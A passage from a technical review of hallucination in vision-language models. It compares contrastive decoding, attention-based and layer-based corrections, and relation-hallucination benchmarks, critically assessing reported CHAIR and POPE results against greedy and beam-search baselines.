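| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
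|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD and constraint | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID and constraint | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with constraint | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Adding VCD's contrast to the constraint made the captions worse on all three models. Adding SID instead made them worse on two models and 1.6 percentage points better on the third, LLaVA-1.5, but with 500 captions a difference of that size could easily be chance. Bendre and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length, so the table doesn't show whether some methods named fewer real objects.

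Next, they replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID. VCD itself scored 57.2%, which is worse than its matched noise, and SID scored 51.8%, about the same as its matched noise. The description doesn't make clear whether each candidate word got its own random number. If all of them shared one, the noise had no effect and the test repeated sampling with the constraint, which had scored 53.4%. Random numbers shouldn't improve a caption either way, so the gap between 53.4% and 51.4% is probably due to chance.

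The two critiques report very different CHAIR values. Yin and colleagues give a CHAIRs score of 21.6% for greedy decoding, 25.4% for VCD and 24.9% for SID. They don't state the prompt, the length limit or which of their three models these results cover. The 21.6% is close to the 20.8% that the HALC paper reports for LLaVA-1.5, while Bendre and colleagues' 50.0% is close to the 50.9% in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026), another paper on a decoding method. Shorter captions would explain the lower values. Within each critique, greedy decoding without contrast did best.

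Neither critique repeats the experiment in which Huo and colleagues reported an improvement from SID. They used greedy decoding, and their uncorrected scores are typical of long captions. Yin and colleagues also combined SID with greedy decoding, but probably for short captions. Bendre and colleagues tested long captions, but ran SID only with sampling.

### Signs that some contrasts help

Bendre and colleagues also measured how the contrast changes the logits of object words, looking at the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step of a caption. They expected a working method to raise the logits of objects in the image and lower those of absent ones. They found this pattern clearly only for SID on LLaVA-1.5, where SID raised the logits of 58.7% of the real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of the absent ones.

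That standard is stricter than it needs to be, because a method also helps if it raises both but raises real objects more. By that measure, SID did what it should on all three models:

| Model | SID: real objects | SID: absent objects | VCD: real objects | VCD: absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +0.51 | −0.19 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.57 | +0.23 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
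| InternVL3 8B | +1.08 | +0.43 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

VCD shows no such pattern. But these averages combine words from different steps and images, so the real and absent objects weren't necessarily candidates for the same place in a caption.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared objects that do compete directly. They wrote a question with five possible answers for each of 2,000 MSCOCO images. In the main version, one object was in the image and four were not. The absent ones included objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The researchers read the logits in both passes before the plausibility constraint could remove anything. They then calculated how much more the contrast raised the real object than the average absent one. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B:

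| Method | Contrast favours the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% of questions | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC, like SID, changes the visual information inside the model. VCD's contrast favoured the absent objects more often than the real one, which is consistent with both critiques. The results for the other three methods contradict the broad claim that contrastive decoding carries no useful signal. SID corrected 288 answers and spoiled 81, but its harmful changes were large, which may be why a stronger contrast made SID perform worse.

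However, the accuracies come from sampling, so they have the same weakness as the early comparisons. Suppose a distorted pass merely halved all differences between the logits. With α = 1, the contrast would multiply the original differences by 1.5, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.67. Sampling would then choose the real object more often whenever it was already ahead, but greedy decoding would give the same answers as before. ICD corrected 135 answers and spoiled only 8, which a lower temperature could also produce. Comparing greedy answers with and without the contrast would show how much of the gain goes beyond this temperature effect.

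The results also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues designed ICD for models like InstructBLIP, but it lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on the questions with one right answer, from 47.2% to 41.7% for the 7B version and from 21.8% to 12.8% for the 13B version. SID and AvisC raised the accuracy of both versions. In a separate yes-or-no test, AvisC was the only one of the four methods that reduced both kinds of error. It raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the rate of false "Yes" answers for absent objects from 8.1% to 7.0%.

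### How well the contrast predicts a hallucination

If the difference between the two passes reveals hallucinations, it should also predict which words are false. In September 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested this with a distorted pass in which they set all the visual features to zero. For each word w they calculated:

grounding score(w) = log p(w with the image) − log p(w without it)

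A score near zero means that the image made little difference to the word's probability. On LLaVA-1.5, the average score fell from 0.39 in the first half of a caption to 0.07 in the second. On Shikra, another open model, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. These averages, from 30 images, suggest a basic difficulty for contrastive decoding. The correction is a multiple of the difference between the passes, and that difference may be small late in a caption, where hallucinations are most common.

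The grounding score also predicted hallucinated objects poorly. In captions for 100 images, it averaged 0.185 for the 115 words that named absent objects and 0.211 for the 9,282 others. Its AUC was 0.574, and 0.588 on a smaller sample of 50 images. On the smaller sample, two general measures of the model's uncertainty predicted hallucinated objects at least as well when reversed. Their AUCs were 0.380 and 0.401, and because an AUC below 0.5 means a measure predicts in the wrong direction, reversing them gives 0.620 and 0.599. Zhao and colleagues consider the grounding score better than both measures, but their comparison uses the unreversed AUCs.

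Zhao and colleagues also turned the score into a decoding method, SAFE, which penalises words with low scores. They compared it with beam search, a stronger baseline than sampling. SAFE raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random questions from 86.7% to 89.0%, but accuracy on adversarial questions fell from 83.6% to 82.6%. The precision and recall figures imply that false "Yes" answers to the adversarial questions rose from about 133 to 252, the same pattern as with VCD. The paper says SAFE had the highest precision on random and popular questions, but in its results beam search had higher precision on both.

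In captions, SAFE lowered CHAIRs from 56.2% with beam search to 53.0%, but it also shortened the average caption from 102.6 to 95.3 words. Dividing CHAIRs by length gives 0.55 for beam search and 0.56 for SAFE, so the improvement disappears. The paper reports 0.62 and 0.60 for the same ratio, perhaps because it uses a different measure of length.

SAFE's largest gain was on MMHal-Bench, where a GPT model judges free-form answers. SAFE scored 3.55, compared with 1.49 for beam search and 1.69 for OPERA, the best of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues advise caution because the benchmark has only 96 questions and the single judge may favour SAFE's shorter, more careful answers.

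### Fair baselines

Switching from sampling to greedy decoding takes no extra passes, and it improves POPE results by as much as many published methods do. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists average accuracies from earlier measurements. They compare greedy decoding with top-p sampling:

| Model | Top-p sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
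| InstructBLIP | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| Shikra | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 60.6% | 76.8% |

Some recent papers still don't compare their methods with greedy decoding. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen and colleagues hid the main objects in the distorted pass and reported gains of 4.5 to 4.9 points over "regular" decoding for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Yin and colleagues' sampling results, averaged over the same three image sources, are 84.0% on random questions, 80.0% on popular ones and 76.7% on adversarial ones. These are within a point of the regular scores, so "regular" probably meant sampling. Their averages for greedy decoding are 88.4%, 85.0% and 81.1%, so object masking would gain about one point over greedy decoding. The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues used corrected labels for the MSCOCO images.

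Huo and colleagues compared SID with greedy decoding and reported a gain of 4.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial questions across three image sources. Yin and colleagues tested the same combination on the same sources and found an average loss of 1.1 points. Bendre and colleagues used only MSCOCO images, but all three versions of POPE, and found a gain of 0.4 points. Neither independent test supports a gain as large as the one Huo and colleagues reported.

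Using a greedy baseline doesn't account for the shift towards "Yes". *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), a paper on a different kind of decoding method, reports how far the share of "Yes" answers is from the correct share. This reveals a shift, but adding a constant to every margin can also bring the share closer to 50%. Reporting false "Yes" and false "No" answers separately is more informative, because a method that makes better use of the image should be able to reduce both. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a method makes wrong.

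The way a program reads the answer can also change the score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examined evaluations that compare the logits of particular "Yes" and "No" tokens instead of reading the generated text. A vocabulary can contain several versions of each word, such as "Yes" and "yes". One rule compared two tokens that the model never chose. When the model had correctly answered "No" to an adversarial question, this rule recorded "Yes" about half the time, and its precision on these questions was 63%. The paper also lists the gains that earlier studies claimed for six methods on the adversarial questions, and four were under two points. Bendre and colleagues also relied on two tokens, but they checked theirs against the recorded greedy answers and found at most two mismatches in 9,000.

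## Corrections that use attention and intermediate layers

Contrastive decoding corrects a model's logits, while other methods intervene inside the model. Some change how much attention the model gives to the image or to earlier words, and others use the provisional predictions of intermediate layers. These methods also need to be compared with greedy decoding or beam search, because many methods can improve on sampling.

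### Penalising columns in the attention map

OPERA, a 2023 method, treats attention sinks in the text as incomplete summaries of the image. It therefore penalises words that continue a column in the attention map, which forms when successive words attend strongly to the same earlier token.

It works within beam search. For each partial text, the program takes the most probable next words, appends each one in turn and reads the attention weights that result. It considers only a recent window of generated tokens. In each column j of this window, it multiplies the weights from token j down to the candidate word w, then subtracts the highest product from the word's logit:

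column score(w) = maxⱼ ∏ᵢ σ × a(i, j), with i running from j to w

corrected logit(w) = logit(w) − α × column score(w)

The scale factor σ keeps the product from shrinking towards zero in long columns, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, a sentence about the frisbee photograph has just ended and the next one begins with "A". The candidates for the next word are "car", with a logit of 2.0, and "bench", with 1.8. The full stop has an attention weight of 0.5 in its own row and 0.6 in the row for "A". In the next row it would have 0.55 if the word were "car" and 0.2 if it were "bench". Scaling these weights by σ = 2 and multiplying them gives column scores of 1.0 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 for "car" and 1.0 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 for "bench". With α = 1, the logits become 0.68 and 1.32, so "bench" now ranks higher. But the penalty does not depend on whether the photograph contains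 a bench. If the full stop had a larger weight in the row for "bench" than in the row for "car", the penalty would have favoured "car".

Because a column may become clear too late to prevent an error, OPERA also records which column scores highest at each step. If the same column keeps scoring highest, OPERA returns to the token where it starts, rules out the token that came next and chooses another. The number of returns is limited to prevent an endless loop.

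Three later papers compared OPERA with beam search on LLaVA-1.5: *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025), *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the CHAIRs scores.

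| Test | Greedy decoding | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Quan and colleagues | – | 51.0% | 47.0% |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | 47.4% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
| Tamjidi and colleagues | 20.4% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

OPERA's advantage over beam search is consistent but small, between 2 and 4 percentage points. In the test by Zhang, Quan and colleagues, recall rose from 75.2% to 78.5%, so OPERA didn't gain by leaving out real objects. Results on other models are less favourable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that OPERA only matched greedy decoding on Qwen-VL-Chat, at 39.6%. On LLaVA-NeXT, Fazli and colleagues found that OPERA worsened the score from 33.0% to 39.4%. OPERA was also eight times slower than greedy decoding in a test by Tamjidi and colleagues, because it tries several candidates for each partial text. It processed 0.09 images per second, compared with 0.72 for greedy decoding.

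### More attention to the image

OPERA reduces reliance on earlier text, while PAI strengthens attention to the image. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Images*, argue that the language model dominates because it is so much larger than the vision encoder. PAI raises the attention score s of each image token before softmax:

new score = s + α × |s|

PAI increases attention to image tokens, which reduces attention to text tokens. It also contrasts the result with a second pass, so it takes almost twice as long as normal decoding.

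Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested PAI on three models and measured CHAIRs:

| Model | Greedy | Greedy with PAI | Sampling | Sampling with PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4% | 22.8% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 39.6% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 25.8% | 25.6% | 34.0% | 32.2% |

PAI halved the hallucination rate for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding but had little effect on the other two models. The comparison doesn't include recall for PAI, so part of the reduction for LLaVA-1.5 may come from captions that mention fewer objects. Settings that suit LLaVA-1.5 may also be wrong for models that encode images differently.

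Another possible reason is that PAI strengthens sinks among the image tokens. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* points out that increasing attention in proportion to the existing scores can amplify irrelevant regions. Suppose a head gives a score of 3 to a patch of empty sky, 1 to the patch showing the bench, and 2 to a word. With α = 0.5, the scores become 4.5, 1.5 and 2.

| | Sky patch | Bench patch | Word |
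|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Weight after | 88% | 4% | 7% |

Total attention to the image rises from 76% to 93%, but attention to the bench falls by half. More attention to the image therefore doesn't always mean more attention to the relevant part.

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* proposes a more selective method, VisFlow. It strengthens attention to salient image regions and weakens attention to the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input. It also addresses excessive dependence on the immediately preceding word.

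### Sinks among the image tokens

Zhang, Quan and colleagues report that strengthening attention sinks among image tokens in the first two layers reduces hallucination, which suggests that sinks are not harmful in general. They call an image token a "vision sink" if its average attention weight exceeds a threshold, such as 0.0015. They call a head "dense" if at least 15% of the 576 image tokens (87 or more) are vision sinks.

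The researchers had LLaVA-1.5 7B caption 5,000 MSCOCO images and counted the dense heads in layers 1 and 2 as it wrote each word. There were usually more dense heads when the model wrote a true word than when it wrote a hallucinated one. An earlier version of the paper, *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024), hypothesizes that concentrated attention in the early layers helps pass image information to later ones.

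The correlation could partly reflect position in the caption. Image tokens come before the text and can't attend to it, so the attention among them stays the same while the model generates text. If the average also includes the attention rows of the generated words, as the formula suggests, it can change as the text gets longer. Hallucinations are more common late in a caption, so a gradual decline in the average would produce the same correlation.

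EVAS, a method from Zhang, Quan and colleagues, finds the head with the most vision sinks in an early layer and copies that head's attention map to all the others. They report that this reduced hallucination in several model families. The copying also overwrites the other heads' own attention patterns, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

"Sink" also has an unusual meaning here. If a head divided all its attention equally among 576 image tokens, each would get 1/576, or about 0.0017, which is above the example threshold. A head can therefore count as dense by attending broadly to the image, even if no token stands out. Zhang, Quan and colleagues similarly argue that sparse sinks narrow the model's focus to a few elements, while dense ones preserve a view of the whole picture. On this reading, EVAS and OPERA are compatible, because both discourage attention from concentrating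 on a few tokens.

Sinks in later layers are closer to the usual meaning of the term. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) examined heads in an intermediate layer of LLaVA-1.5. Some heads put most of their attention on a few meaningless tokens but still responded weakly to relevant parts of the image. The paper proposes freeing the attention that goes to the sinks so that these weak responses have more influence.

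The evidence that moving attention away from image sinks reduces hallucination is mixed. Vissink, a 2025 method, does this in the middle and deep layers. When Zhang, Quan and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5 7B, POPE accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 84.0% for beam search, but CHAIRs was slightly worse, at 52.4% compared with 51.0%. In the experiments on other models described earlier, removing image sinks changed accuracy very little. Any claim that sinks cause hallucination therefore has to specify the tokens and layers. The claim has some support for punctuation in the text, but not for image tokens in general.

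### Using earlier layers

Attention and the predictions of intermediate layers both provide information about what the model has taken from the image. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* identifies the middle layers as crucial for processing images. Liu (2026) writes in *HTDC* that several methods draw on earlier layers because the later ones increasingly reflect language priors.

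DeCo, introduced in 2024, adds evidence from an earlier layer to the final logits. It takes the most probable words after the last layer and searches a range of earlier layers for the one that gives any of these words the highest probability. It then uses that probability, p, to weight the layer's logits:

corrected logit = final logit + α × p × earlier logit

Suppose the last layer gives "car" a logit of 2.0 and "bench" 1.8, while an earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 1.5. If α × p is 0.3, adding 0.3 times the earlier logits raises "car" to 2.15 and "bench" to 2.25. DeCo only helps if the earlier layer favors the right word. Bendre and colleagues' probes on LLaVA-1.5 could predict by layer 12 which absent objects would get a false "Yes", so some errors develop early.

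DoLa, first used on text-only models, subtracts an earlier layer's logits from the final layer's. It has done little to reduce hallucination in captions. For LLaVA-1.5, Tamjidi and colleagues measured a CHAIRs of 20.2% with DoLa and 20.4% with greedy decoding.

In January 2026, Fazli and colleagues studied how early in a model's layers its next-word prediction forms. For each earlier layer, they added up the probabilities of the 40 words that were most probable after the last layer. In InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, this total rose earlier for true object words than for hallucinated ones. The gap was clearest at about layers 20 to 30.

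Their correction mixes the vector saved from the end of the prompt into the model's current one at layer 10:

new vector = (1 − α) × current vector + α × saved vector

One version keeps α fixed. The other averages the 40-word total over all layers and increases α when the average, M, is low:

α = α_max × cos(π/2 × M/β), or 0 if M is above β

For InstructBLIP, the maximum was 0.4 and β was 0.7. In one caption, M was only 0.11 when the model was about to start a sentence with "There", so the correction was almost at full strength. The model wrote "The" instead and avoided an invented detail.

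The table shows CHAIRs and coverage, which is the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention. Coverage is measured on AMBER, a separate benchmark with its own images.

| Model | CHAIRs: uncorrected | CHAIRs: fixed α | CHAIRs: varying α | Coverage: uncorrected | Coverage: varying α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 55.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 50.4% | 48.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.6% | 32.4% | 32.2% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
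| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 60.6% | 60.4% |

The small loss of coverage suggests that the model isn't just naming fewer objects. Fazli and colleagues don't state how they decoded the uncorrected captions. Their 55.2% for LLaVA-1.5 is closer to what Bendre and colleagues found with sampling (57.4%) than with greedy decoding (50.0%), so they may have used sampling. Even then, the improvement would be much larger than the difference between sampling and greedy decoding.

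Varying α needs two passes per word, while the fixed version needs one extra pass for the whole caption. The two did about equally well on CHAIRs, but the varying version had a lower share of false mentions on LLaVA-1.5 (10.9% compared with 13.8%). On MMHal-Bench, the varying version lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 72% to 57% but left LLaVA-NeXT's at 47%.

### Editing the stored image once

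Zhang, Sun and colleagues intervene even earlier, before the model writes its first word. When a model processes the image and prompt, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to calculate their attention scores, and mix in the values. Every word of the answer draws on these vectors, so changing them once can affect the whole text.

To find a useful change, the researchers took 100 examples from MSCOCO and gave the model two versions of each image, one showing only the objects and the other only the background. They averaged the differences between the stored vectors for the two versions to get one direction for the keys and one for the values. They obtained similar directions for text by comparing the object words in a caption with its other words.

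For a new image, the method adds these directions to the stored vectors in every layer:

new key = key + λ₁ × key direction

new value = value + λ₂ × value direction

It applies the image directions to all the image tokens and the text directions only to the last token of the prompt. The model then decodes as usual. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared CHAIRs with and without the edit:

| Model | Greedy | Greedy with edit | Beam search | Beam search with edit |
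|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4% | 15.4% | 47.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 39.6% | 20.6% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | 25.8% | 19.2% | 27.0% | 15.6% |

These are large gains over strong baselines, and decoding took at most 2% longer per token. But the edited LLaVA-1.5 also left out some real objects. With greedy decoding, its F1 score fell from 75.3% to 72.7%, while CHAIRi fell from 13.7% to 5.4%. If precision is one minus CHAIRi, recall dropped from about 67% to 59%. For every 100 annotated objects, the captions would then name about 59 real ones instead of 67, and 3 false ones instead of 11. That is still a useful tradeoff, but part of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects.

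Stronger edits lowered F1 further and made the captions much shorter. The researchers chose the strengths by trying many combinations, and the results they show are CHAIR scores, so the chosen settings may suit CHAIR particularly well. On AMBER, which includes images from outside MSCOCO, the share of false mentions in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still fell from 6.1% to 3.8% with greedy decoding.

The edit helped much less on yes-or-no questions. With greedy decoding, accuracy on AMBER's questions rose by 0.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.2 for DeepSeek-VL-Chat. The edit also raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE from 79.9% to 82.2%, but that comparison used only sampling.

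### Correcting only when the model hesitates

Liu argues that correcting every word wastes time and can damage predictions that were already sound. HTDC (Hesitation-Triggered Differential Calibration) runs extra passes only when the model's preference keeps changing from layer to layer. At each sampled layer j, it reads the provisional probabilities of a small set of words and compares the latest change with a running average of the changes:

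hesitation = 1 − cos(latest change, average change)

If each layer strengthens the preference for "bench", the changes point the same way and hesitation is close to 0. If one layer moves towards "bench" and the next towards "car", it is high. The program combines the average over the layers with the number of sudden peaks to get a weight w between 0 and 1. Above a threshold, it runs two more passes, one with a degraded image and one that keeps the image but removes the content of the question:

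corrected score = s + w × [λ₁ × (s − s_degraded image) + λ₂ × (s − s_empty question)]

Here s is the word's score in the normal pass. HTDC is thus a form of contrastive decoding that switches on and off automatically. On MME's yes-or-no questions, it ran the extra passes at 5.3% of steps and took 17% longer than normal decoding, while VCD took 178% longer. Liu doesn't report the slowdown for long captions, which might trigger the extra passes more or less often.

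| Model | CHAIRs: regular | CHAIRs: HTDC | Recall: regular | Recall: HTDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.2% | 11.6% | 61.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.6% | 4.4% | 46.8% | 39.4% |

On Qwen3-VL-4B, a much newer model, HTDC removed most of the invented objects but also about a sixth of the real ones. DAMO, an older method that smooths the changes between layers, did about as well, with a CHAIRs of 3.4% and a recall of 39.6%. Liu doesn't say whether "regular" decoding in the caption tests was greedy.

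The POPE tests used greedy decoding, and the gains on MSCOCO images were tiny. Accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 85.1% to 85.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 88.5% to 88.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B. On adversarial questions about GQA images, LLaVA-1.5 improved much more, from 68.3% to 74.3%. The accuracy and F1 figures for these 3,000 questions imply that false "Yes" answers fell from about 914 to 688, while false "No" answers rose from about 36 to 83. A constant shift towards "No" could produce the same pattern.

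Removing parts of HTDC also casts doubt on the explanation that it works by making the model use the image more. Without the degraded-image pass, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs stayed at 11.6% and POPE accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.3%. Without the empty-question pass, CHAIRs rose to 18.2%, the same as with no correction. Liu calls the degraded-image pass indispensable for captions, but in these figures, the whole reduction in CHAIRs comes from the empty-question pass.

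### Checking object words with another model

Tamjidi and colleagues' method, Test-Time Hallucination Mitigation (TTH), checks object words with CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, and leaves the vision-language model's attention and internal vectors unchanged. At each step, TTH takes the ten most probable next words and uses WordNet, a dictionary database, to find those that name objects. If there are at least two, CLIP compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of bench" and "a photo of car".

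The program rescales CLIP's scores to the range of the model's own logits for these words, then mixes the two:

new logit = H × CLIP score + (1 − H) × original logit

H measures the model's uncertainty about the object words, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even choice. If "car" has a logit of 2.0 and "bench" 1.8, H is 0.99, so the choice depends almost entirely on CLIP's scores. If the logits are 5 and 1, H is only 0.13, and "car" still leads by 4.48 to 1.52 even if CLIP scores the bench higher. TTH therefore can't correct a hallucination in which the model is confident. It also can't correct one if no other object is among the ten candidates. LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP model as its vision encoder, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

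Tamjidi and colleagues compared TTH with both greedy decoding and beam search, using three samples of 500 MSCOCO images:

| Model | CHAIRs: greedy | CHAIRs: beam search | CHAIRs: TTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4% | 30.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% | 20.3% | 15.2% |

They don't report recall, but BLEU, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, was slightly higher than with greedy decoding for all three models. The captions therefore probably didn't become much less complete.

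With greedy decoding, TTH processed 0.59 images per second, compared with 0.72 for greedy decoding alone, so each image took about 22% longer. The CHAIR results for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 instead used beam search with three beams, which is slower. Tamjidi and colleagues acknowledge that TTH is of limited use for yes-or-no questions, because the answer contains no object word to check, and that it doesn't correct colours or sizes.

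The 2026 corrections differ in what they change, when they act and how much time they add. The CHAIRs figures below are all for LLaVA-1.5, but they can be compared only within a row, because caption lengths probably differed between rows.

| Method | What it changes | When | CHAIRs | Baseline | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill-time intervention | Stored keys and values | Once, before the first word | 47.4% to 15.4% | Greedy | At most 2% |
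| HTDC | Scores of candidate words | When the model hesitates | 18.2% to 11.6% | Not stated | 17% on yes-or-no questions |
| TTH | Logits of object words | When several objects compete | 20.4% to 14.3% | Greedy | About 22% |

None of these three papers reports results for a large current model. The most recent model they test, Qwen3-VL-4B, has only four billion parameters. Users of a commercial system usually can't edit its stored vectors or read its layers, so only its developer could apply prefill-time intervention or HTDC. TTH needs less access, but it still has to read and change the logits before each word.

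### Models that fill in words out of order

All the methods so far are for models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, and keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. It then predicts the remaining blanks again, using the words it has kept. An early mistake can therefore affect words on both sides.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, give the example of a photograph of the basketball player Stephen Curry and a question that mentions a golf club. The model is confident about "golf" because of the question, fills it in early and ends up describing a golfer. VIGOR changes the order in which the model fills the blanks. It runs a second pass without the image and ranks each predicted word by how much the image raises its probability:

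visual gain = (p − q) + log(p / q)

Here p is the word's probability with the image and q its probability without it. Suppose "golf" has p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, and "Curry" has p = 0.6 and q = 0.05. Ordinary decoding would fill in "golf" first. VIGOR gives "golf" a score of 0.22 and "Curry" 3.03, so it fills in "Curry" first. The model then predicts the rest of the answer with that name in place.

Chen, Qin and colleagues compared greedy decoding with and without VIGOR on two diffusion models, LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO. In captions of up to 64 tokens, VIGOR reduced CHAIRs from 32.7% to 24.8% for LLaDA-V and from 33.3% to 26.1% for Lumina-DiMOO. The gains were smaller at 512 tokens. VIGOR roughly doubles the computation because it adds a second pass at every step.

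Average accuracy on POPE rose by 4.7 points for LLaDA-V and 2.6 for Lumina-DiMOO. Lumina-DiMOO's F1 rose by 8.3 points on average, and from 66.8% to 79.3% on popular questions about MSCOCO images. If accuracy on those questions rose by about the average amount, the model must also have given more false "Yes" answers for F1 to rise that much. The caption results are therefore better evidence that filling in image-dependent words first reduces hallucination.

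## Errors about relations between objects

Most of the tests described so far check whether an object is in the image, and a model can pass them while misdescribing what is happening. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a photograph of a person walking a bicycle. LLaVA-1.5 easily tells that the person is with a bicycle and not a motorbike, but has trouble telling whether the person is walking or riding it. CHAIR would find no error in the caption "A person is riding a bicycle", because both objects are in the photograph.

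Spatial relations like "left of" and "under" depend on where the objects are, while actions like "riding" and "pushing" depend on smaller details, such as whether the person's feet are on the pedals. A single photograph doesn't always show which action is taking place. For example, a man with a frisbee at his fingertips may be catching it or throwing it.

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead separates "perceptive" relations, which are concrete and directly visible, from more abstract "cognitive" ones, such as "watching", which a viewer has to infer. In practice, its perceptive relations are mostly prepositions and its cognitive ones mostly verbs, so "eating" counts as cognitive even though it can be as visible as "behind".

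### Three relation benchmarks

R-Bench, a benchmark by Wu, Ji and colleagues, has 11,651 yes-or-no questions about images from the captioning dataset nocaps. The researchers chose nocaps to avoid images the models had seen in training. A language model wrote candidate questions from human captions, and the researchers removed more than half of them as faulty. Image-level questions ask whether a relation occurs anywhere in the image. Instance-level questions ask whether it holds between two objects marked with coloured boxes or masks.

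*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers spatial relations, actions and comparisons of size, with about 15,000 yes-or-no questions and 7,500 open ones. Half of the yes-or-no questions contain a false statement. For spatial relations, the researchers swapped the objects, so "the dog is left of the cat" becomes "the cat is left of the dog", which a model can't reject by knowing which things usually go together. For actions, they used a plausible alternative, such as "man bakes cake" for "man eats cake".

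Reefknot has more than 20,000 questions based on the relations annotated in Visual Genome. They are yes-or-no, multiple-choice with four options, or open-ended. The table shows the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o answered correctly. The MMRel results cover only real photographs.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel, spatial | 50.5% | 59.1% | 50% |
| MMRel, action | 67.7% | 79.7% | 50% |
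| MMRel, comparison | 61.7% | 94.8% | 50% |
| Reefknot, perceptive, yes-or-no | 62.3% | 67.4% | 50% |
| Reefknot, cognitive, yes-or-no | 66.0% | 73.7% | 50% |
| Reefknot, perceptive, four options | 32.0% | 59.1% | 25% |
| Reefknot, cognitive, four options | 49.0% | 88.5% | 25% |
| Reefknot, perceptive, open | 47.1% | 57.3% | – |
| Reefknot, cognitive, open | 45.4% | 51.2% | – |

On MMRel's spatial questions, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than guessing. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it accepted 98% of the true statements but also about 80% of the swapped ones. VCD and OPERA didn't help, with accuracies of 50.8% and 51.2%.

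Zheng and colleagues say that perceptive errors are 10% more common than cognitive ones across all models and settings, but both models in their table did worse on cognitive relations when the questions were open. Perceptive errors exceed cognitive ones by the most when there are four options, perhaps because the wrong options were chosen at random. A random verb is often absurd for a given pair of objects, while a random preposition may be true, since a cup on a table is also near it.

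Wu, Ji and colleagues trace many relation errors to associations learned from captions. When shown a cat in a football kit with a ball, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking the ball, but it answered correctly when the question said "cat". Captions also contain fewer words for relations than for objects. Across 591,753 MSCOCO captions, the researchers found an average of 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words per caption. No relation word appeared in 97,522 of the captions, while only 419 had no object word. This evidence is only correlational, as it is for object hallucination.

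### Whether 40% of hallucinations concern relations

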